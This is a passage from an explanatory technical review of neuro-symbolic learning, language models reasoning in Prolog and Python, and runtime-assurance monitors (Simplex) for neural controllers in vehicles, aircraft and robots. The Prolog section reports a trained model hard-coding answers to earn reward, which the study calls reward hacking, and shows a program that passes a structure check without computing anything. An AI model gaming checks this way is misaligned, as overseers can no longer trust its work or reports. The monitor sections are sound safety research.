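| Bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Even the network that learned directly from concept labels scored only 60.3 on the concepts, so some errors come from the difficulty of the pictures rather than from shortcuts. The gap between 39.4 and 60.3 is a better estimate of the harm from training on actions alone. For some actions, that training made the network produce a single combination of symbols for every situation, much like the merged mapping.

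The last row is a concept bottleneck model from other researchers. It did well on both actions and concepts, but it also uses unnamed concepts, which let information reach the decision without passing through the named ones. It also lacks DeepProbLog's guarantee that the actions obey the rules.

### Remedies and their costs

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but in the worst case annotators have to label every combination of concepts, and each yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. The labels can also be poor. In BDD-OIA, many pictures that permit a left turn are not labeled with the concepts that would justify one. Concept supervision failed to fix the symbols for that action, and it lowered the score for actions from 71.4 to 68.2.

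A few labels can be enough in theory and still fail in practice. In the task with 16 digit pairs, labels for 4 and 9 determine every other digit through the sums, yet on their own they hardly improved two of the three systems. Only one solution remains for a perfectly trained network, but training isn't guaranteed to find it. The labels helped much more when combined with the spread penalty.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit as an anchor, so that the network has to match each symbol to an example of it. This requires little labelling, but it relies on the network representing images of the same concept similarly. Digits meet this condition better than street scenes do, and the 2026 review by Marconato and colleagues lists prototypes of this kind as successful on digit tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

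Training on several tasks at once rules out more of the mappings. If the car also had to learn the ambulance's decisions in emergencies, only 4 of the 27 mappings would remain. All four would give safe actions under both rules, but they could still be wrong about the light whenever a pedestrian is present.

In the 2023 experiments, networks that learned to add three pairs of digits had a digit score of 0.0 on all three systems, and networks that learned to multiply them scored 37.6 to 78.1. Learning both operations raised the score to at least 98.3. Multiplication leaves the digit 2 undetermined because 2 occurs only in 0 × 2, but addition determines its value. This approach requires a second set of labels and a task that removes the right ambiguity, which takes effort to find. For instance, combining addition with identifying the larger digit can still leave shortcuts.

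Reconstruction requires a second network, the decoder, to recover the input from the symbols, so two different situations can no longer share the same combination of symbols. This excludes the merged mapping but not the swapped one, because the decoder can learn to reconstruct a person from "red light". In the driving example, 3! = 6 mappings remain. In the digit experiment, reconstruction alone improved nothing and lowered the sum score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3. Reconstruction is also hard to apply to a street scene, because the decoder has to reproduce a whole background unrelated to the symbols.

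Separate extractors need no concept labels when the input already comes in pieces, such as two images of digits. A dashcam picture isn't divided this way, so someone has to provide boxes around the pedestrians and traffic lights or use a detector that finds them. The detector then does much of the grounding, and its mistakes carry over into the symbols.

When no remedy is practical, a system can still indicate which symbols are doubtful. A single network does this badly if it treats the symbols as independent. Suppose it detects a lone pedestrian and represents its uncertainty by giving both symbols a probability of 0.5. The rule's formula then gives P(stop) = 0.75, and the loss rises from 0 to about 0.29, so training pushes the network towards a confident answer.

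An ensemble method called bears avoids this penalty by training several extractors and rewarding them for disagreeing about the symbols. One extractor may label people "pedestrian" and another may label them "red light", while both give "stop" a probability of 1. Averaging their outputs gives each symbol a probability of 0.5 and leaves "stop" at 1. Confidence stays high for a symbol on which all the extractors agree, such as "green light" in a larger version of the task.

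According to the 2026 review, an ensemble of five to ten extractors is enough in practice, and annotators can save effort by labelling the most doubtful symbols first. NeSyDM, a later method, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the symbols step by step. It flags doubtful symbols at least as well as an ensemble does, but neither method corrects them. The members of an ensemble may also agree on a wrong meaning because they all learned the same shortcut.

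Researchers are still looking for remedies that need fewer labels. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) trains on task labels alone but favours symbol combinations that fit an ontology, a formal description of how concepts are related. This preference can separate two symbols only if the ontology treats them differently.

### The limits of learning from labels

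The review also restates an impossibility theorem that another Yang and colleagues published in 2024. The theorem applies whenever the average number of symbol combinations a label rules out is below the maximum. In the driving task, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so if both labels are equally common, the average is 2 and the maximum is 3. When the theorem applies, some extractor has a label loss of zero and an unlimited concept loss, however much data the engineers collect.

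A logarithmic loss becomes infinite as soon as a network is certain and wrong about one kind of picture, as it is under the swapped mapping, so "unlimited" sounds worse than it is. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find such an extractor. But it does mean that a low label loss alone never limits how wrong the symbols are.

The theorem assumes a network that can learn any mapping. In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a more hopeful result for systems that apply one network to each of *k* separate items. The rule must give a different answer for each item when that item is repeated *k* times, as addition does with 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on. The concept error is then at most on the order of the label error raised to the power 1/*k*. For two digits this is a square root, so a label error of 1 per cent allows a concept error on the order of 10 per cent. The result also requires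 sufficiently varied training pairs, so it doesn't cover training on the 16 even and odd pairs, which never repeat a digit.

Engineers can also check whether a set of rules allows wrong meanings before they train anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint problem, in which the unknowns are the meanings of the network's outputs and the rules are the constraints. The symbols are safe if the problem has exactly one solution. By default, the paper considers only one-to-one mappings, so its counts are not comparable with the 27.

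A safe set of rules must provably pass a swap test. Exchanging two meanings in a valid solution must always break a rule. The driving rule fails this test because exchanging "pedestrian" and "red light" changes no label. But a set of rules can pass and still be unsafe. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each is one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two meanings breaks the rule, but shifting all three gives (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1), which both satisfy it.

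Takemura and colleagues therefore provide one program that searches for every alternative solution and another that adds facts such as "this output means 1" until only the intended solution is left. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large problems. If shortcuts exist, a few well-chosen labels may be enough to rule them out. In an example with four outputs and eight valid mappings, one label leaves two mappings, and a second leaves only the intended one.

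Searching only for one-to-one mappings can give false reassurance. One of the paper's examples uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, and it has a single one-to-one mapping that gets every sum right. But a network that reads 2 and 4 as 3, and 3 as 2, also gets every sum right. The program can search without the restriction, and an auditor should use that option because the networks trained on BDD-OIA did merge situations.

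These results all assume a fixed rule. If a system also learns its rule, as a concept bottleneck model does in its head, a wrong rule can compensate for wrong symbols, and there can be far more shortcuts. The 2026 review reports that concept labels may then produce accurate concepts but not the correct rule.

### Symbols from pretrained models

Engineers can now take their symbols from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, instead of learning them from "stop" and "go" labels. Marconato and colleagues expect this to help, because a model that has to match huge numbers of pictures with captions probably needs to separate basic concepts such as colour and shape. If the engineers also freeze the model, training on the driving labels cannot change the meaning of its "pedestrian" symbol. The model can still fail to recognise a pedestrian, as the perception software of a test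 car did before a fatal crash in 2018.

The evidence so far is mixed. The review cites studies from 2025 in which vision-language models misidentified basic visual concepts, so labeling training data with these models can introduce errors. It also describes an experiment in which Stein and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to name the symbols in a problem and write a program that uses them. The models sometimes produced wrong symbols that still led to high accuracy. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but no fixed rule created the ambiguity, so the counting formula doesn't apply. Whether foundation models also learn shortcuts in the strict sense is an open question.

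## A language model trained to reason in Prolog

A language model can write a whole logical program as well as name its symbols, and a conventional logic engine can then derive the answer. Prolog is a programming language made for such engines. Its programs consist of facts and rules:

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cy).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and names that begin with a capital letter are variables. The last line means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Given the query `grandparent(ann, Who)`, the engine finds that Y is Bob and returns `Who = cy`. It can list every fact and rule it used, and the list is complete because the engine has nothing else to work with.

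This is why many researchers hope such a derivation can serve as a faithful record of reasoning. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a language model translate logic problems for symbolic solvers, describes the reasoning as guaranteed faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition can fail in simple cases. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, followed by the statement that Harry read *Walden*. If the translation omits that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book, the solver returns "uncertain".

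The record can also be uninformative, because the language model may work out the answer before it writes the program.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for structure

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on school maths problems. They chose Prolog because a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. For each problem, the model writes its reasoning in prose and then a Prolog program, whose output counts as the answer. The reinforcement learning method they used scores several responses to each problem and makes the better ones more likely.

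The study combined four prompts with three reward schemes. The basic prompt gives little more than a template. The structured prompt also requires numbered reasoning steps and intermediate calculations in the program, and the reflective prompt adds a review of the reasoning. The declarative prompt requires a named fact for every number in the problem, such as `bags_per_trip(james, 10)`.

- The correctness scheme gives 2 points for the right number, 1 for a wrong number and 0.5 for a program that runs without producing a number. It adds smaller rewards for Prolog syntax and format.
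- The similarity scheme also rewards resemblance to a reference program.
- The structure scheme further rewards named facts or rules and arithmetic constraints, which Prolog writes in curly brackets. It cuts this structure reward by 80 per cent if the program simply assigns a number to the answer.

The structured prompt with the correctness scheme was the most accurate combination, solving 89.87 per cent of 375 validation problems. The model had up to 20 attempts at each problem and stopped at the first program that returned a number, even if the number was wrong. A version trained on more problems scored 80.21 per cent on the official test set.

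Mellgren and colleagues concluded from the logs that the most accurate model reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the final computation. They also measured structural validity, the share of programs with at least one constraint and at least one named fact or rule besides `solve`, which returns the answer. The table gives accuracy and validity with up to 20 attempts.

| Prompt | Accuracy, correctness scheme | Validity, correctness scheme | Accuracy, structure scheme | Validity, structure scheme |
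|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.33% | 0.27% | 82.93% | 0.00% |
| Structured | 89.87% | 1.60% | 83.73% | 89.60% |
| Declarative | 66.93% | 94.67% | 62.40% | 90.40% |
| Reflective | 88.53% | 1.33% | 87.73% | 91.47% |

According to the paper's results table, validity under the declarative prompt rose from 49.60 per cent with a single attempt to 94.67 per cent with up to 20, both with the correctness scheme. Accuracy also rose, from 34.40 to 66.93 per cent, because the extra attempts replace programs that return no number. The paper's text attributes the increase in validity to the structure scheme instead. With equal numbers of attempts, the structure scheme slightly lowered both validity and accuracy under this prompt.

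The structure scheme did transform the programs under two other prompts. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points (23 of the 375 problems) with the structured prompt, but by only 0.8 points (three problems) with the reflective prompt. When the model had a single attempt, the losses were 21.1 and 2.4 points, respectively. Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, but the reflective prompt nearly avoided it.

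### One word problem, two programs

In one of the study's examples, Louise needs 60 cakes and has already baked half of them. Today she bakes half of the remaining cakes, and the next day she bakes a third of what is then left. How many does she still have to bake? The model trained with the structured prompt and the correctness scheme worked through every step in prose and reached 10. Apart from a line that loads the arithmetic library, its program was:

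```
solve(C) :-
    C = 10.
```

An auditable program for the same problem could be:

```
cakes_needed(60).
solve(Left) :-
    cakes_needed(Total),
    { Unbaked = Total - Total / 2 },
    { AfterToday = Unbaked - Unbaked / 2 },
    { Left = AfterToday - AfterToday / 3 }.
```

The engine executes both programs faithfully. For the longer one, it looks up 60 and computes 30, 15 and 10. For the shorter one, the full derivation is that the program sets C to 10. If Louise needed 120 cakes, an auditor could change the fact in the longer program and get 20, but the shorter program contains nothing to change except the answer. If the model had made a mistake in its prose and set C to 12, the engine would have returned 12 with an equally faithful derivation.

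Both programs earn the full 2 points for correctness. Mellgren and colleagues interpret the model's behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the designers wanted. That interpretation fits the structured prompt, which asks for calculations inside the program, but it fits the basic prompt less well. The basic prompt's template contains the line `{X = final numeric answer}`, so a model that writes a bare number there is following instructions.

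In the study's multiple-choice tests, the prompt instructs the model to set X to the number of the option it has chosen, so Prolog serves only as an output format. The model answered 58.13 per cent of a set of science questions correctly, slightly more than a published result for a model with 7 billion parameters. Mellgren and colleagues take this as evidence that using Prolog can compensate for a smaller model, but Prolog did none of the reasoning in this test.

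### What the structure score misses

Structural validity is a check of form, and a program can pass it without calculating anything:

```
answer(10).
solve(Left) :- answer(X), { Left = X }.
```

This program counts as valid because it contains a named fact and a constraint. It would also avoid the penalty for assigning a number inside `solve`, because the number is in a separate fact. The study doesn't report that the model learned this trick, but the validity score could not have detected it.

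A program can also count as invalid even though it calculates the answer. In another example, Michael has 36 pets, of which 25 per cent are dogs, 50 per cent are cats and the rest are bunnies. The model's final program was `solve(X) :- {X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}`, and the engine computed the answer, 9. The program is invalid because it has no named fact or rule besides `solve`. A validity of 1.60 per cent therefore does not mean that all the other programs returned a precomputed number.

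Even a valid program can be easy to misread. One of the study's declarative programs includes `hourly_wage(Walter, 5)`, which looks like a fact about Walter, but the capital letter makes `Walter` a variable, so the line means that everyone earns $5 an hour. The answer is still right because the problem has only one worker. If the program listed a second worker's wage in the same way, the engine could use Walter's wage for both.

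These results come from one small model and mostly from one kind of task. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2025) trained related models with up to 7 billion parameters to solve the same kind of problem in Prolog. They also saw programs with hard-coded values, frequently from the smaller models, but did not report how common these were.

### Comparing the prose with the program

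*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a program takes its answer from the prose. It examined 2,000 responses from three larger models to scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking tasks. The models wrote Python or solver input instead of Prolog, and were told to let the program solve the problem.

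In 85 per cent of the responses, the model still did some of the solving in prose, but only 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9 per cent, used any part of an answer from the prose. Of these, 47 printed an answer they had not computed, and 40 of the 47 came from one model on one task. The other 116 fixed some of the decisions in advance or arranged the search to reach the answer already found. A separate language model classified the programs, and a person who checked 40 of them agreed with it on 38. Larger models may therefore solve a problem in prose, but they usually also write a program that solves it.

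Checking a program's output can't show whether the program is hard-coded or independent. When the prose answer was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed. When it was wrong, all 19 hard-coded programs failed, but 32 per cent of the 84 independent programs still found a correct answer.

Warnings in the prompt reduced solving in prose by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced times, places and durations with placeholder names and supplied the real values only when the program ran. In tests of two models on two scheduling tasks, this cut the text devoted to solving by 97 per cent without lowering accuracy. In the cakes problem, the prompt would contain a placeholder name instead of 60, so the model could not write 10 into its program. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure.

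Training can also move more of the work into code without reducing accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write a short plan and then only blocks of Python, with later blocks using the results of earlier ones. It averaged 78.1 per cent on five sets of competition problems, compared with 73.8 per cent for a similar model that alternates between prose and code.

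Hwang and colleagues also report that 99.2 per cent of the model's final answers appeared in the output of its code. This is weaker evidence, because a program that prints a precomputed number would also pass this check. The model can also put some of its reasoning in comments, which the Python interpreter ignores. In the paper's main example, the model uses a comment to argue that a loop can safely stop early.

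### A controller that runs without the model

A model cannot work out the answer in advance if the program it writes has to respond to measurements that haven't been taken yet. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write such programs as controllers for hot steel rolling. A heated slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

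Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers as short Python functions and revised them after seeing detailed results from a simulator. The finished function chooses every action without the model, so anyone can trace an action to the lines that produced it, and no hidden reasoning can affect the choice. For example, if the steel is more than 25 degrees too hot, the best controller waits 5 to 40 seconds, depending on the difference.

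That controller's average reward was 55.5 on the eight scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a deliberately simple controller written by hand. On a wider set of 81 cases, it reduced the average temperature error from 38.8 to 7.7 degrees, but it exceeded the limits on force or torque 13 times, compared with 4 for the simple controller. The reward penalised passes that exceeded these limits but did not rule them out.

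The best controller also failed to finish 5 of 42 cases outside the original range. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm slightly exceeded the largest permitted reduction of 3.4 mm, so the rule for making a final pass did not apply. Another rule requested a reduction of about 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignores because it is below 1 mm. The thickness stayed the same, so the controller repeated the request until the run ended. Readable code made it possible to find the exact cause, but only after the failure. None of the 11 formal requirements in the automated audit covered progress towards the target.

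The audit proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers it examined, including that they never roll the steel thinner than the target. The proofs show that every action on a list of permitted actions is safe. Since the simulator enforces this list, the same bound would also apply to a neural controller. Readability matters more for properties that depend on the controller's own logic, and here the audit tool had errors. An early version reported a proof for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. This was false for the best controller, which requests a reduction of 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. Siboni and colleagues found the error when they ran the audit on the whole collection.

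The design makes the policy readable but loses the language model's ability to respond to something new while the mill is running. The function receives ten numbers, such as thickness and temperature, and cannot interpret a camera image or an operator's message. When it stalls, someone has to notice and change the code or switch to another controller. Keeping four controllers and choosing the best for each job in simulation reduced the failures from five to one, but this requires an accurate simulator. Siboni and colleagues tested only in simulation and did not compare their controllers with neural ones, so they could not say how much performance the readable design loses.

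## Neural flight controllers with a verified backup

The limits in the steel-mill simulator restrict a controller's actions, whether or not anyone understands how it chooses them. Aircraft engineers use the same principle to fly with controllers they cannot verify. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

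*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which software checks an untrusted controller's commands during operation and overrides the unsafe ones. The untrusted controller can be a person or a neural network. Auto GCAS only compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain, so it doesn't have to determine why a pilot is diving.

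### The rule for accepting a command

In the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, an untrusted controller proposes a command and a monitor predicts the state that would follow. A switch then passes the command on or replaces it with one from a backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to prove safe. The standards body ASTM based its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft on this design.

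It isn't enough for the monitor to check that the next state is free of collisions. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer save it. A state therefore counts as safe only if the backup, starting from there, could avoid every forbidden state indefinitely. If *S* is the set of safe states and *F*(*x*, *u*) is the state that follows when the system receives command *u* in state *x*, the rule is:

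send *u* if *F*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *S*; otherwise send the backup's command

Suppose the system starts in *S*. If the monitor accepts a command, it has checked that the next state is in *S*. If it refuses, the backup keeps the system in *S*. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system stays safe whatever the untrusted controller proposes. The proof doesn't depend on how that controller works, so engineers can replace it freely.

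Suppose a vehicle approaches a parked lorry at 20 m/s. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks a new command every 0.1 seconds. The vehicle needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop, and it travels 2 metres between checks at 20 m/s. The table shows what happens to the command "keep speed".

| Gap now | Gap after 0.1 s | Needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 48 m | 40 m | accepted |
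| 42 m | 40 m | 40 m | accepted |
| 41 m | 39 m | 40 m | refused |

At a gap of 41 metres, the backup brakes at once and the vehicle stops 1 metre from the lorry. The monitor would reject a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² at any gap below about 42.8 metres, because the vehicle would then have to stop from a higher speed.

The monitor here is explicit because it uses a formula that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit monitor, such as the one in Auto GCAS, simulates the backup's manoeuvre during operation and checks where it leads. Implicit monitors are easier to design for complicated systems, but their prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated manoeuvre.

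Some systems replace the abrupt switch with a filter that changes the proposed command as little as possible. At a gap of 41 metres, braking at about 2.5 m/s² for one period would be enough to keep the vehicle in a safe state, so a simple filter would apply that instead of the full 5 m/s².

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on several conditions besides the logic of the switch:

- The system starts in a safe state.
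- The model of its motion is accurate, unlike the warehouse robot's braking tests, which left out the full pallet and the wet floor.
- The monitor receives the true state, which it doesn't if the perception software misjudges what is ahead.
- The brakes can carry out the backup's command, and the monitor finishes each check in time.
- The list of forbidden states covers every relevant danger.

Engineers can relax some of these conditions by adding a margin or by checking every state that could follow within a known range of error. But wide margins cause unnecessary interventions, and people may respond by turning the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

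Auto GCAS is designed to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would no longer clear the ground. It doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. Pilots can also interrupt it or switch it off. These exceptions are sensible, but they mean the bound applies only while the system is on and allowed to act.

Safety limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft has to leave its permitted airspace to avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first and may therefore break the airspace limit. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

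### Identical logs from different networks

Suppose engineers test two neural networks in the vehicle that approaches the lorry, one trained to save fuel by holding a steady speed and the other to ram whatever is ahead. Both output "keep speed" at every check. The monitor accepts the command every 2 metres from 51 metres away to 43, then rejects it at 41 and brakes. In both tests the vehicle stops 1 metre from the lorry, and the logs are identical.

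The log correctly explains the braking, since another period at 20 m/s would have left too little room to stop, but it doesn't explain the five accepted commands. If the lorry had driven off, the fuel-saving network would have held its speed and the other would have accelerated after it. An auditor with only the logs could not have predicted this difference, although the monitor would have prevented a collision in both cases if its assumptions held.

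Recording the refused proposals would help a little, because it would show that neither network had tried to brake. But the record would not show why a network made a proposal, and the monitor never uses that reason.

### Checking the backup's plan in flight

It is difficult to prove in advance that a backup controller for an aircraft is safe, because the aircraft's equations of motion are nonlinear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command, and a backup that is also untrusted extends it into a complete plan, such as "keep speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a stop".

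A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan stays safe and ends in a state that will remain safe, the module stores it and sends its first command. If the plan fails this check or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan it stored. A system that starts with a safe plan therefore always has one, even if both controllers produce nonsense. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the untrusted controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the backup always finds that plan and the module always confirms that it is safe.

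Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s that start in a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so they would meet in the middle without intervention. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers had mostly analysed with two aircraft at a time. A plan passed only if it ended with the aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart, so that they could continue straight ahead without meeting again. The table gives the closest distance between any two aircraft when the collision-avoidance networks were directly in charge and when Black-Box Simplex was used, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

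| Aircraft | Networks in charge | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but sent them on large detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their direct routes and intervened only as much as the limit required. With 15 aircraft, the traffic formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. The stored plans can show that each move was safe, but not why this pattern arose.

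The half-foot margin in the last test also depended on the accuracy of the model. The decision module predicted the flights with the same equations that moved the simulated aircraft, so it had no modelling error to allow for. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues did allow for sensor errors and disturbances, and computing all the states that could result took about 2 milliseconds.

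The aircraft would need more computing power. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so a single processor handling 15 aircraft in turn could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. If a check finished late, the module would follow its stored plan. This would keep the system safe, but the module would take over from the main controller more often.

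### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in charge after a switch until someone restores the main controller by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) makes the return automatic and retrains the network while the backup is in charge.

Their test vehicle was a simulated rover that drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. The backup takes over if the network's command would bring the nearest obstacle within the braking distance plus 0.21 metres, or 0.41 metres in total at full speed. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. This gap prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

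While the backup is in control, the network continues to propose commands, but they are not carried out. A simulator works out where each command would have led, and training applies a large penalty if the result would have triggered the switch. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of runs in which it made a move that would have triggered the switch fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training brought less improvement.

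They also tested an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by giving insulin. Its backup can only switch off the pump. It cannot remove insulin from the body, so the monitor has to intervene before an excessive dose. In all 1,000 test runs, a deliberately undertrained network made a move the backup could not have recovered from. After 61 updates, it made no such moves.

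Another experiment by Phan and colleagues shows that the penalty is essential. They trained networks to balance a pendulum without it. Whenever a network proposed an unrecoverable command, the backup's command replaced it in both the simulation and the training data. When tested without the monitor and backup, these networks made an unrecoverable move in every one of 1,000 runs, after about 15 of a possible 500 steps. Networks that were penalized for their own bad proposals made no such moves. The monitor had made training safe in both cases, but the networks trained without the penalty had not learned that their own commands were bad.

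### Whether networks come to depend on the monitor

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) examined this problem in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 networks, ten with different random starting points for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, monitor and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each trained network 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. A large drop in performance without the monitor meant that the network had come to depend on it.

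Only some of the networks came to depend on the monitor. One group, trained on two-dimensional docking with an implicit monitor and no penalty for interventions, docked successfully in 92 per cent of tests with the monitor on and 34 per cent with it off. With a penalty, the gap was smaller (73 and 46 per cent). In three dimensions, networks trained with a penalty did about equally well with and without the monitor (89 and 92 per cent), and all the pendulum networks in this comparison succeeded either way. Even within a group that depended on the monitor overall, some networks didn't need it, depending on the random starting point.

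Success rates also may not reveal how much a controller depends on its monitor. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches the dock, but it can break this limit on the way and still dock correctly. The next table shows results for two-dimensional docking with an explicit monitor. For flights with the monitor off, the last column gives the average number of steps in which the spacecraft broke a limit and the average flight length.

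| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 59.6% | 47.4% | 132 of 261 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67.2% | 68.3% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85.3% | 83.2% | 155 of 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88.2% | 89.2% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Monitor, training on corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

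Networks trained with a monitor but no penalty docked almost as often when the monitor was removed, but they broke a limit in about two-thirds of their steps. Networks trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty broke a limit in half of their steps, so the monitor was not the only cause. Neither group's training included an incentive to learn the limits. Training on corrected commands failed completely, much as it had on Phan's pendulum.

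Across the experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training without a monitor but with a penalty for violations was the most reliable method. If the system must stay safe during training, they recommend a monitor and a penalty for interventions. Of the monitors, Explicit Simplex worked best. They attribute this to its late interventions, which let the network gather more varied experience.

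They also conclude that a monitor helps PPO more than SAC, the other learning algorithm. The docking tests are weak evidence for this, because their rewards had been tuned for PPO. In the two-dimensional task with the explicit monitor, no group trained with SAC docked in more than 6 per cent of tests.

### A policy that uses the room the monitor leaves

A monitor can also change what a network learns, even if it rarely intervenes after training. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies (networks that choose actions) to decide both what command to give and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits save computing and communication, but a pendulum or a small drone can tip over in the meantime. If the predicted tilt is too large, the monitor replaces the policy's choices with a conventional controller's command and the shortest wait. The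 policy receives a penalty for each override, and its input indicates whether the monitor has just intervened.

The trained policies waited 1.45 to 3.51 times as long between commands as a conventional method that calculates a safe wait from a formula. They also let the pendulum tilt further, typically about 5 degrees, compared with 0.2 degrees under the conventional method. When Haroon and colleagues removed both the overrides and the penalty, the best policies waited only 54 to 79 per cent as long. They conclude that the monitor shapes what the policy learns and gives it a "hard safety floor" to use.

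The experiment removed the overrides and the penalty together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The best policies triggered the monitor in at most 0.04 per cent of steps, so most of the effect probably came from training rather than from overrides after training.

Such a low intervention rate doesn't prove that a policy can do without its monitor. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass in the cart-pole balancing task by 30 per cent, the monitor had to intervene in 13.9 per cent of steps, though every run still ended safely. An auditor who had only seen records from normal conditions would have found almost no sign that the policy needed the monitor.

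The record may not show whether the backup works. For a drone modelled in three dimensions, the proof that the backup steadies the system failed at the chosen update rate. The policy never triggered the monitor in the tests, including those with altered mass and disturbances, so the record contained no overrides and gave no sign that the backup lacked a proof.

Explanations of a network therefore have to specify which monitor was present in training and in use. A network that behaves safely under its monitor may behave unsafely without it. If engineers change the monitor, they need to retest the network's performance, because the network may have learned to rely on the old limits. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

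### Extending Simplex to foundation models

The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models to perceive and plan. The untrusted part would be the whole process that turns camera input into commands. For example, a drone might use neural perception to build a symbolic world model (a list of named objects and their positions) and use it to choose a landing site. A monitor would check this world model against safety rules. It could block individual actions or hand control to a simple backup that hovers or aborts the landing.

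The agenda proposes research and doesn't test a complete system of this kind. It also identifies several gaps. A braking limit can be written as one formula, but "select a safe landing site" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the ground, the weather and the acceptable risk. Foundation models could draft such rules, though people and formal tools would have to check them. No monitor can check some properties during operation, because they depend on future events or hidden physical states, or take too long to compute.

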